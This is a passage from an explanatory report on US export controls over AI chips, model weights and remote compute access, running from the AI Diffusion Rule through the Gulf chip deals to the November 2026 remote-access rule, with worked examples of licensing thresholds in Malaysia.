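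The rule also added a warning sign, or red flag, to BIS's guidance for exporters. It applied to any provider about to help train a controlled model for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside Tier 1. BIS told the provider to ask whether the customer intended to export the finished model. If so, the provider should apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that a provider going ahead without a licence might have "aided and abetted" a violation.

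BIS was thinking of a foreign company's American subsidiary that rents chips in the United States. The subsidiary could train a model and receive the weights without an export. A violation would occur only when it sent the weights to its parent, after the provider had finished its work. BIS intended the red flag to make the provider ask about any such transfer before training began.

### How the control on model weights would have worked

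The red flag depended on the licence requirement for weights. Renting a chip was not an export, but sending a file of weights to another country could be. Suppose the Singapore subsidiary rents 30,000 H100s in Malaysia from a local company without validated status. It runs them for four months at 40 per cent of their rated speed, which comes to about 1.25 × 10^26 operations, and keeps the weights private. The control would have applied as follows:

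1. The model has passed 10^26 operations and its weights are unpublished, so they fall under entry 4E091 unless an equally capable published model exists.
2. The weights come from a computer in Malaysia, but the computer contains Nvidia chips that are subject to US export law. BIS treated such chips as major components of a plant, and the weights as the plant's product. That put the weights under US jurisdiction too.
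3. When the subsidiary downloads the weights to Singapore, they move from one foreign country to another, which counts as a reexport. A handover within Malaysia could count as a transfer.
4. Weights in entry 4E091 need a licence for every destination. The licence exception covers only companies from Tier 1, so a company with a Chinese parent cannot use it.
5. BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

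This control partly closed the gap left by BIS's 2009 opinion. It made one kind of computing output a controlled item, and the red flag warned the provider that it could share the blame for an unlicensed export.

Gibson Dunn said the claim of jurisdiction over foreign weights had "breathtaking scope", because nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology. The firm doubted that BIS could enforce the claim, since foreign developers might not know about it or might refuse to apply for licences. Weights are also easy to copy, and BIS conceded that it would be difficult to stop them from spreading once someone had diverted them.

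The subsidiary could also have left the weights in Malaysia and run the model on the rented chips there, sending only answers to users in China, so that no weights crossed a border. BIS might have argued that the provider had transferred the weights to its customer inside Malaysia, but the rule does not address a customer that trains a model on rented machines and leaves it on them. A provider with validated status could not have done the training.

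### Why published models were exempt

A developer that publishes its weights gives a copy to everyone, so requiring a licence to send them to one country would achieve little. BIS also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It cited small research groups that study model safety and small companies that had built leading translation applications with open models. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

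The exemption had a large effect on remote access because some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models. Entry 4E091 excluded any model that "has been" published, so the exemption applied only after publication. If a developer trained a large model on rented chips in Malaysia and downloaded the weights to Beijing before releasing them, it would still have needed a licence for the download. But it could have uploaded the weights directly from Malaysia to a public website and then downloaded them like anyone else.

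It is less clear whether a validated end user could have trained such a model for a Chinese customer. The weights would still have been unpublished when training passed 10^26 operations, which suggests that the ban applied. But the guidelines ended with a statement that nothing in them applied to or prevented "intentional publication" of weights. A provider could have argued that training a model for release was part of publishing it, though the statement more naturally reads as protecting only the release, not the months of training before it.

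A company could also train a published model further and keep the result private, as long as the extra training stayed within 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the operations needed to match the most advanced published model, whichever was higher. A cluster of 30,000 H100s could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in about three weeks.

The threshold for closed models would also have risen as published models improved. Entry 4E091 excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have been controlled. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was freely available. A Chinese developer could have freed some of its own closed models from the control by publishing a very strong model.

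### How far the conditions went

Gibson Dunn wrote that BIS hoped to close the rental loophole by making the main exceptions conditional on not renting AI compute to users from Tier 3. But the law firm Wiley wrote in its alert on the November 2026 rule that US controls had generally not barred such rentals until that rule took effect. Wiley is correct about the law in practice, since BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Under that rule's text, many rentals would have remained lawful even if BIS had enforced it.

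Part of the difference may come from the rule's introduction, where BIS described the Tier 1 buyer's promise as covering access "sufficient to train" a controlled model. If that phrase had been binding, a provider could not have rented out a cluster large enough to train such a model, even for other uses. But the certificate that buyers had to sign used the narrower words "for training". *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulation, still had that wording in August 2026.

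The restrictions on a provider would have depended on how it had obtained its chips:

| How the provider obtained the chips | Standing conditions on renting them to the Singapore subsidiary |
|---|---|
| As a validated end user | No training of controlled models, and no support for Chinese military or intelligence bodies |
| Under the exception for Tier 1 | No training of controlled models |
| Under the exception for small orders | None specific to rental |
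| Under an ordinary licence | Only those that BIS wrote into the licence |
| By purchase inside the United States, without validated status | None |

The red flag, the weights control and the older bans on certain uses applied in every case, but none of them prevented the subsidiary from renting chips for inference or for training smaller models. With 30,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, it could have trained a model for about three months before reaching 10^26 operations, and then started training another.

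The conditions were broader than Gibson Dunn's description in one respect, because they applied to customers from Tier 2 as well as Tier 3. An Indian developer with no connection to China would have needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model on a validated end user's chips, whether they were in Mumbai or Texas.

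## What replaced the shares after May 2025?

The United States did not set new shares. After BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, an American provider could place any share of its chips abroad, and in most countries it needed no licence. Exporters still needed licences for the Gulf states, where the Commerce Department approved set numbers of chips for named companies and later made agreements with individual governments. The department also drafted a general rule that would have tied very large exports to investment in the United States or to security guarantees, but withdrew it in March 2026.

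### Where exporters still needed a licence

The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations until November 2026, but BIS enforced only part of it. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS enforced it for destinations in Country Group D:5, and in D:1 and D:4, which cover national-security and missile-technology concerns. BIS did not enforce it for countries that also belonged to A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. It kept enforcing the headquarters test everywhere.

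Malaysia was in none of the three D groups. Under the shares, the American provider with 1,000,000 chips could have put at most 70,000 there. After the shares ended, it could have put 300,000 there without asking BIS. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were both in D:4, so the same provider generally needed a licence to send them any advanced AI chips.

BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also confused some exporters about the headquarters test. The rule had moved the test for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide requirement, so they asked whether the test had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the test still applied. BIS added that, "until further notice", bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because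 of the guidance.

### The May 2025 guidance on training for Chinese companies

On 13 May 2025 BIS also published guidance on cloud customers, as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes three activities that may require a licence:

1. A company supplies advanced chips to a cloud provider or anyone else, knowing that the recipient will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
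2. A cloud provider already has the chips, and their use or user changes so that they serve such training.
3. A US person provides support or services, knowing that they may assist such training.

The requirement applies only if someone who knows about the training also knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Suppose an exporter sells chips to a Jakarta provider and knows that a Beijing company will rent them to train a shopping assistant. Under the guidance, the exporter does not need a licence. It may need one if it knows that the model is meant for a Chinese military-intelligence unit.

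The second activity differs from the 2009 opinion, in which BIS looked for a shipment or transmission. In the guidance, BIS relied on the definition of a transfer within a country, which includes a change of end use or end user, so a provider could need a licence for chips that never leave the building. The third activity could apply to an American engineer who works for a foreign cloud company.

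BIS warned companies not to "self-blind" to avoid the requirement. It also said it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support these military uses. BIS could do this even if the company had not broken any rule. Exporters generally need a licence to supply foreign parties on the list, so for a foreign provider that needs new American chips every year or two, being listed may be a more serious threat than a fine.

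Companion guidance told exporters to examine data centres more closely if they can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. For scale, EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that a planned expansion in Saudi Arabia will use 84 megawatts for about 27,000 chips. At that ratio, 10 megawatts would power about 3,200 chips.

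Morrison Foerster point out that these documents are not regulations, though they raise the standard of checking that BIS expects. The documents left ordinary commercial training for Chinese companies outside the licence requirement, and the three activities do not include inference.

### The first Gulf approvals

On 15 May 2025, two days after the guidance, American and Emirati officials signed an agreement in Abu Dhabi for a five-gigawatt AI campus, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. Under a preliminary deal that year, the UAE could import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to Freifeld's Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

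The approvals that followed in November 2025 were much smaller. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised two companies to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. They were G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. A GB300 has more than twice the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, so each approval still exceeded the 50,000 H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a whole country.

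That same week Humain announced a larger plan to deploy up to 600,000 units of Nvidia's technology over three years, according to SpaceDaily, and said it was expanding into data centres in the United States.

The department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. Hawkins reported in Bloomberg's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the approvals would not describe the conditions either. Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* reports that the Saudi talks covered where the chips would be stored, who would have what level of access and which network they would join. The American side prohibited Chinese equipment in the data centres. Saudi Arabia also had to give government-to-government assurances, according to a draft rule described by Alper and Nellis of Reuters.

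Neither company planned to serve only its own country. G42 (2025) said it was building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on the Abu Dhabi campus, for the American developer OpenAI. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has described AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The number of chips approved for the UAE is therefore a poor guide to how much compute Emiratis will use, or who else will use it.

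Supporters saw the approvals as a way to win markets. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argued that codifying the security standards would encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. But much of the detail of those standards remains in unpublished agreements, so other countries cannot copy it.

### The draft rule of March 2026

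In early 2026, Commerce officials considered turning the Gulf approach into a general rule. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), the officials' draft would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Alper and Nellis saw a document that set stricter conditions for larger numbers of chips.

| Number of chips | Condition under discussion |
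|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | A licence, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that prevents it from linking them into a cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export-control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centres by the foreign country, or security guarantees |

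The AI Diffusion Rule had largely exempted close allies, but this draft would have applied to them too. The reported conditions concerned buyers and their governments and set no maximum for any country or provider. A government that wanted 300,000 chips could have bargained for them, whereas under the Diffusion Rule a provider at its 7 per cent limit would have had to build elsewhere first.

Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the rule could help stop chips being diverted to China. But he called the licence requirements "overly broad" and said they raised concerns that the Trump administration wanted negotiating leverage over allies more than security. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was debating new rules and denied that they would resemble the Biden framework. It cited its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which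 had both agreed to invest in the United States, and said officials were discussing how to formalise that approach.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about a week after the first reports. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) gives no reason for the withdrawal but quotes an official as saying that discussions had been preliminary. The administration went back to dealing with one country at a time.

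### Licence-free chips for the UAE

On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from D:4 and added it to A:5. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only country in A:5 outside the multilateral export-control regimes, in which governments coordinate their controls. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips in the UAE but lifted it for approved recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
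- G42 and its cloud company, Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The July rule does not limit how many chips these recipients, including Microsoft and G42, may import. Under the shares, Microsoft could have put up to 7 per cent of its compute in the UAE if it had held universal status.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status. The rule does not define that phrase, but the test concerns the operator's nationality, and the chips would stay in Abu Dhabi.

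Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, another Emirati company.

The rule requires every end user of licence-free chips to be an approved entity. BIS did not explain whether a company that rents G42's chips counts as an end user, but it would not under the reasoning of the 2009 opinion. The older controls on military and weapons uses still apply to everyone on the list.

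Critics focused on this gap. In *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, Mattone (2026) reported fears that G42's capacity could end up rented to Beijing. According to Freifeld, earlier licences for companies like G42 had been contentious partly because the companies might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official said the new system would leave no room for debate within the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reported concerns about diversion to China. She also objected that an Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, which she called "the Trump crypto company".

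The UAE's main published commitment in return is to invest in the United States. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. This is the closest successor to the old home-country share. If the UAE had to pay for one chip in the United States for every chip installed in the UAE, half of those chips would be in the United States.

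But BIS did not say whether the investments must match in dollars, chips or electrical power, or by what date. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, the UAE's ambassador (Al Otaiba, 2025) listed data centres, chip factories and critical minerals among the kinds of Emirati investment. The promise also comes from a government, so it does not limit any provider. An American company could move most of its own compute to Abu Dhabi while an Emirati fund paid for another company's data centre in Texas. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) judged it unclear what the United States had gained.

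### The agreement with Qatar

Under the agreement with Qatar announced on 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

This two-to-one division splits one country's chips among operators, whereas the old shares governed how each operator spread its chips across countries. A single American company could use all 200,000, however many chips it owned at home. The two parts are also separate ceilings, so QAI could receive its full 100,000 even if American companies built nothing.

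The department gave a number of chips but did not specify a chip model. The November 2025 approvals used GB300 equivalents, which account for performance, as TPP does. If the 300,000 ceiling is a plain count of chips, Qatar's total compute will depend on which models the operators buy, and newer models will provide more compute within the same ceiling.

The department said the agreement sets requirements for physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks, in which a provider establishes who its customers are. It added that "prior deals with other countries in the region" also contain rigorous security requirements. BIS will monitor compliance. The announcement does not list the customers that an operator must refuse.

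### What had arrived by late 2026

The official statements give export ceilings but not the number of chips delivered. The clearest evidence of working equipment comes from Saudi Arabia. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported at the end of August that a system built with AMD's MI355X chips was serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond".

Humain's 84-megawatt expansion, announced in October, was still a plan. Its roughly 27,000 chips would equal, in number, about three-quarters of the November 2025 ceiling. Humain planned to start installing them in the last quarter of 2026 and to add a newer model in 2027. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer.

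The first 200 megawatts of Stargate in the UAE were due to start operating in 2026, but EconoTimes still described this as an expectation on 26 October. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then resigned and was soon reappointed. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) said this had thrown the company into turmoil, and Hancock's *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026) warned that it could complicate the Gulf's plans.

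### How the arrangements compare with the shares

| Arrangement | What it fixes | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the AI Diffusion Rule | A proportion of each provider's compute | The limits, but not providers' reports to BIS |
| May 2025 guidance | A kind of customer and use | The text, but not what a supplier knew |
| November 2025 approvals | A quantity for each of two companies | The ceilings, but not the conditions |
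| UAE rule of July 2026 | The recipients, with no quantity | The list of recipients, but not how many chips each has |
| UAE matching investment | Possibly a proportion between two countries | Little, without a published formula |
| Qatar agreement | A quantity, divided between American operators and QAI | The ceilings, but not the detailed customer conditions |

Outsiders could not have verified the shares either, because providers would have sent their inventories to BIS in confidence. But BIS would have received each provider's worldwide figures, which none of the published Gulf terms requires. BIS may learn how many chips G42 or QAI has without learning what proportion of an American provider's compute is abroad.

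## How does the November 2026 US rule restrict remote access?

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to send AI chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to Chinese companies. A data centre that already has its chips can also need a licence if it later begins to provide that much compute to Chinese customers. These requirements are in § 744.24, a new section of the Export Administration Regulations. The same rule requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, but exempts chips going to American companies.

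BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment on it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act as its authority for skipping prior notice and comment on the 132-page rule. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. As of early December 2026, the rule remained in place as first published. BIS will enforce it, but according to the bureau's press release, the National Security Council and the Treasury Department directed the work and did the drafting.

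The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean what other documents call "artificial intelligence", not machines that are more intelligent than people. BIS took the term from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, according to a footnote. "Advanced SI semiconductors" are AI chips of the kind BIS already controlled.

### Chips, suppliers and data centres

Section 744.24 covers the advanced chips in entry 3A090 of the control list and the computers in entry 4A090 that contain them. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers related equipment that BIS lists under encryption, and the software and technology that go with all these items. It excludes separately shipped high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package with AI processors.

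A supplier needs a licence if, at the time of the transaction, it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips, which includes being aware of a high probability. For example, if Nvidia sells chips to a Taiwanese server maker that ships finished servers to Malaysia, Nvidia may not know which data centre will receive them. If the server maker knows that the data centre's largest customer is in Shenzhen, it would need the licence. Suppliers and data centres must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who owns or controls them, so a supplier cannot safely avoid the licence requirement by asking no questions.

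US export law usually exempts foreign-made products if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value, typically up to 25 per cent. Morrison Foerster explain that § 744.24 has no such exemption. A controlled American chip stays covered after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server, however small its share of the server's value.

The section applies to data centres "wherever located". Its text uses the list of countries under US arms embargoes to determine which customers bring a data centre under the section, although Johnson describes the new restrictions as covering data centres in those countries. A data centre in Norway is covered if it serves a Chinese company. But the requirement applies only when someone exports, reexports or transfers the chips, so it generally does not cover an operator in Texas that bought its chips inside the United States.

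### Which customers count

BIS applies the headquarters test to the data centre's customers, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts. A German carmaker's subsidiary with its own headquarters in Shanghai also counts.

Having a Chinese minority shareholder does not by itself mean that a Singapore company meets the test. Its provider should still look into the shareholding, because due diligence covers "direct or indirect ownership or control".

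The rule applies even when a restricted company rents through a middleman, because it covers "direct or indirect access" to compute and compute provided "to or for" such a company. If a Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore reseller, knowing the reseller will rent them to a company in Shenzhen, the data centre is giving the Shenzhen company indirect access. The word "for" may also cover a contractor in India that rents the chips in its own name to train a model for the Shenzhen company.

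The November 2026 rule covers almost any use of the chips, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule's conditions on cloud customers mainly concerned the training of very large closed models. BIS says it wants to prevent the "training or running" of advanced models. A provider in Malaysia therefore needs a licence to rent 30,000 chips to a Chinese company for running a chatbot.

### How much compute is significant

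The rule treats access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, as significant. Newer chips have higher TPPs, so fewer are needed to reach the threshold. According to Nvidia's published specifications, a B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 2,250 by 16 gives a TPP of 36,000. The GB300, a later Blackwell product, performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives 60,000. If a chip's result differs between number sizes, its TPP is the highest one.

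| Chip | Approximate TPP | Number that reaches 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Because BIS fixed the threshold in TPP, the number of chips it allows will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises it.

The threshold is far below what is needed for a cluster that trains the most advanced models. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the 2025 rule's frontier mark. In one year they could perform about 10^25, roughly the number used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

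A low threshold makes it harder to split a large rental into parts small enough to escape the rule. A company that wanted 30,000 H100s without any of its providers needing a licence would have to rent from about 40 unconnected data centres, and would struggle to train a single model across them. The low threshold also means that many Chinese customers who don't aim to develop frontier models will need a provider with a licence.

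TPP measures capacity at one moment, so a short rental can exceed the threshold while a long one stays below it. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, but if it rents 700 for a year it stays below, although it gets about 18 times as much computing done.

### Adding up customers and sites

Law firms' summaries of the rule differ on whether providers must add together the computing power they rent to separate Chinese customers. If a data centre rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, each company uses about 1.6 million TPP, but together they use 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster describe a data centre that provides more than the threshold to "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests adding the ten together. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to compute provided to "an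 entity", which suggests counting each separately.

The rule also adds up compute across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Large cloud providers often connect their sites this way so that a customer's work can continue elsewhere if one site fails. If a provider rents 300 H100s to the same Chinese company at each of three linked sites, the total is 900 chips, or 14.2 million TPP. If the sites were not linked, each group of 300 would be counted separately and would stay well below the threshold.

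The firm advises providers with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Doing so could make it easier to calculate their total and show BIS how they counted. The firm also names the threshold and the method for calculating the total as key subjects for public comments.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Providers don't need a licence for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos in a social-media feed. BIS exempted them because they "do not pose the same national security threat". A Chinese online retailer could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to decide which products to show its shoppers.

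The exemption depends on what the chips are used for. A social-media company may also want chips for work other than recommender systems, such as training a language model, generating video or running a chat assistant. If it ran its video feed on 5,000 rented chips by day and trained a language model on them by night, then on a natural reading the exemption would not cover the training. Its provider would need some way to tell the two uses apart.

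The exemption could matter a good deal in Malaysia. Mustaffa (2026), in *Sudden chill amid a boom*, reports that industry sources expect the rule to affect data centres unevenly, because some of them host social media and e-commerce applications. Much of that work may fall outside the exemption, since a shopping site also has to process payments and store records. But a provider can run those tasks on ordinary servers, which § 744.24 does not cover.

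### Later changes and existing services

A data centre may take on a Chinese customer years after buying its chips, so BIS also made the rule apply to later changes in how a data centre abroad uses them. The data centre's owner or operator, or any other party that makes the transfer, must get a licence before the data centre starts to provide significant compute to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster note that this duty applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale, so it also covers second-hand buyers.

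Data centres already providing significant compute to Chinese companies before the rule was published have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Counting from 19 November 2026, the period ends on 17 February 2027. Providers must have the licence by then, so a provider that applies in February may run out of time while BIS considers the application. A separate provision allows some shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect to arrive under the old terms if they do so within 30 days.

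A provider that continues without a licence after the 90 days will "face future export restrictions". That wording probably reflects the limits of export law. If a provider keeps renting the same chips to the same customer, nobody exports them and their use does not change, so BIS would have difficulty calling the rental an unlicensed export. But it can stop the provider from getting more American chips.

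### A customer in Malaysia that grows past the threshold

Suppose a Malaysian company owns 4,000 H100s in Johor, where most of the country's new data centres are. It bought them in early 2026, when exporting them to Malaysia required no licence. Its only Chinese customer is the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen AI developer.

1. In October 2026 the subsidiary rents 500 chips, or 7.9 million TPP. When the rule takes effect in November, the operator needs no licence, because the rental is below the threshold.
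2. In January 2027 the subsidiary asks for 300 more. The total would be 800 chips, or 12.6 million TPP. The operator knows who the parent company is, so it needs a licence before it provides the extra chips. The companies that sold it the chips a year earlier need none, provided they did not know at the time that this would happen.
3. While BIS considers the application, the operator can keep renting out the original 500 chips. It can also add about 250 of the 300, which brings the total close to 760.
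4. If BIS grants the licence, the operator can provide all 800 chips on whatever conditions BIS attaches. If BIS refuses, the operator must keep the rental below the threshold or find other customers for the remaining chips.

If the operator provides all 800 chips without applying for a licence, it makes an unlicensed transfer within Malaysia. The Export Control Reform Act allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum if that is higher, and prison terms of up to 20 years for wilful violations. American officials may find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States. They can more easily restrict its supply of new chips by putting it on the Entity List. Nvidia or a server maker that learned of the rental would also need a licence under § 744.24 before sending chips for use in it.

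An Entity List designation can cut a company off from local suppliers too. Mustaffa reports that on 24 November 2026 the United States listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and six related entities. Malaysia's trade ministry then arranged for data-centre operators to be told not to host the seven entities, lease them space or provide them with services. That case concerns suspected diversion of hardware, but a data centre listed for unlicensed rentals could face similar treatment.

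The operator could also pass the threshold without renting out more chips. Replacing the subsidiary's 500 H100s with 500 B200s would raise the rental from 7.9 million to 18 million TPP. The supplier of the B200s would then need permission both because the chips would provide significant compute to a Chinese company and because they would be going to Malaysia.

If the subsidiary had already been renting 800 H100s in October 2026, the operator would have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

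### How BIS will decide on applications

BIS will review applications under § 744.24 case by case, without the presumption of denial it uses when a Chinese company wants to own chips outside China. A Singapore provider applying to rent 1,000 H200s to a Beijing company's subsidiary may therefore have a better chance of approval than an exporter applying to sell the subsidiary the same chips.

BIS's January 2026 rule on chip exports to China indicates what BIS may ask providers for. The rule requires applicants to list every remote user that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia or any of five other countries (Federal Register, 2026). BIS could ask a provider in Malaysia for the same information, and it could limit a licence to particular customers or amounts of compute.

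### The licence requirement for five countries

The rule's other main restriction applies to all advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferred within them. It does not depend on the 12 million TPP threshold or on Chinese customers. For example, a Malaysian hospital group that wants to install chips for its own patients needs its supplier to obtain a licence.

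BIS chose these countries because of what it calls a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that someone might send the chips on to an unauthorised user. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for the choice and does not show how much of the problem new licences would solve, compared with better enforcement of existing controls.

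A licence application lets BIS look at the buyer and its customers before the chips arrive. Under § 744.24 alone, BIS has to rely on suppliers and data centres to recognise that they need a licence. In the five countries, nearly every sale to a non-American company now goes to BIS first, so BIS can ask about Chinese customers even if the supplier knows of none.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatened to act against countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and mentioned import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. A government could therefore face trade penalties for failing to police rentals that its own laws allow.

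Malaysia's government has accepted part of the policy. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data-centre operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government was also asking Washington to clarify the restrictions, and would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements.

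By 1 December Johari was asking the United States to name the companies that import Nvidia's advanced chips into Malaysia. He said the authorities lacked proper records of these companies and were struggling to enforce the rules, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not extend them to companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he was discussing a condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. The November rule restricts chips entering Malaysia or changing hands there, so accepting the export condition would not settle how Malaysia treats foreign-owned data centres.

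### The exclusion for American companies

A supplier does not need a licence under the five-country requirement if the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States or with its ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster say that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report such transactions to qualify for the exclusion.

The table shows when a supplier needs a licence to deliver new chips.

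| Owner and location of the data centre | Serves only local customers | Provides more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | No licence, but the transaction must be reported | Licence under § 744.24 |
| Malaysian or Japanese company in Malaysia | Licence because of the country | Licence on both grounds |
| Japanese company in Japan | No licence | Licence under § 744.24 |
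| Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan | Licence under the older headquarters test | Licence on both grounds |

American companies thus have an advantage in the five countries. If an American and a Japanese provider both want to build in Johor, the American one can take delivery as soon as its supplier has the chips, while the Japanese one has to wait for BIS. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Japanese company could have applied for universal status on nearly the same terms as an American one, because Japan was in Tier 1.

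The November 2026 rule also imposes lighter conditions on American providers, because it does not require them to keep a set share of their chips in the United States. They can put any number of chips in Malaysia without a licence under the five-country requirement, as long as their suppliers report the shipments.

BIS may find American companies easier to supervise, since it can fine a parent company in the United States and demand its records. But a provider's nationality is weak evidence of who its customers are. An American provider in Johor can rent 700 H100s to a company in Shenzhen without permission, just as a Malaysian provider can, and each needs permission to rent it 800. Of the two, BIS examines only the Malaysian provider's purchase before the chips arrive.

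It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers chips that a Malaysian company rents to American customers. Morrison Foerster summarises the exclusion as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". If a Malaysian company buys 10,000 chips and rents them all to Microsoft, it could argue that Microsoft is the end user and that the chips need no licence. The reasoning in BIS's 2009 opinion weakens that argument, because a customer who rents computing capacity does not receive the chips.

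### Why the licence is for the chip and not the rental

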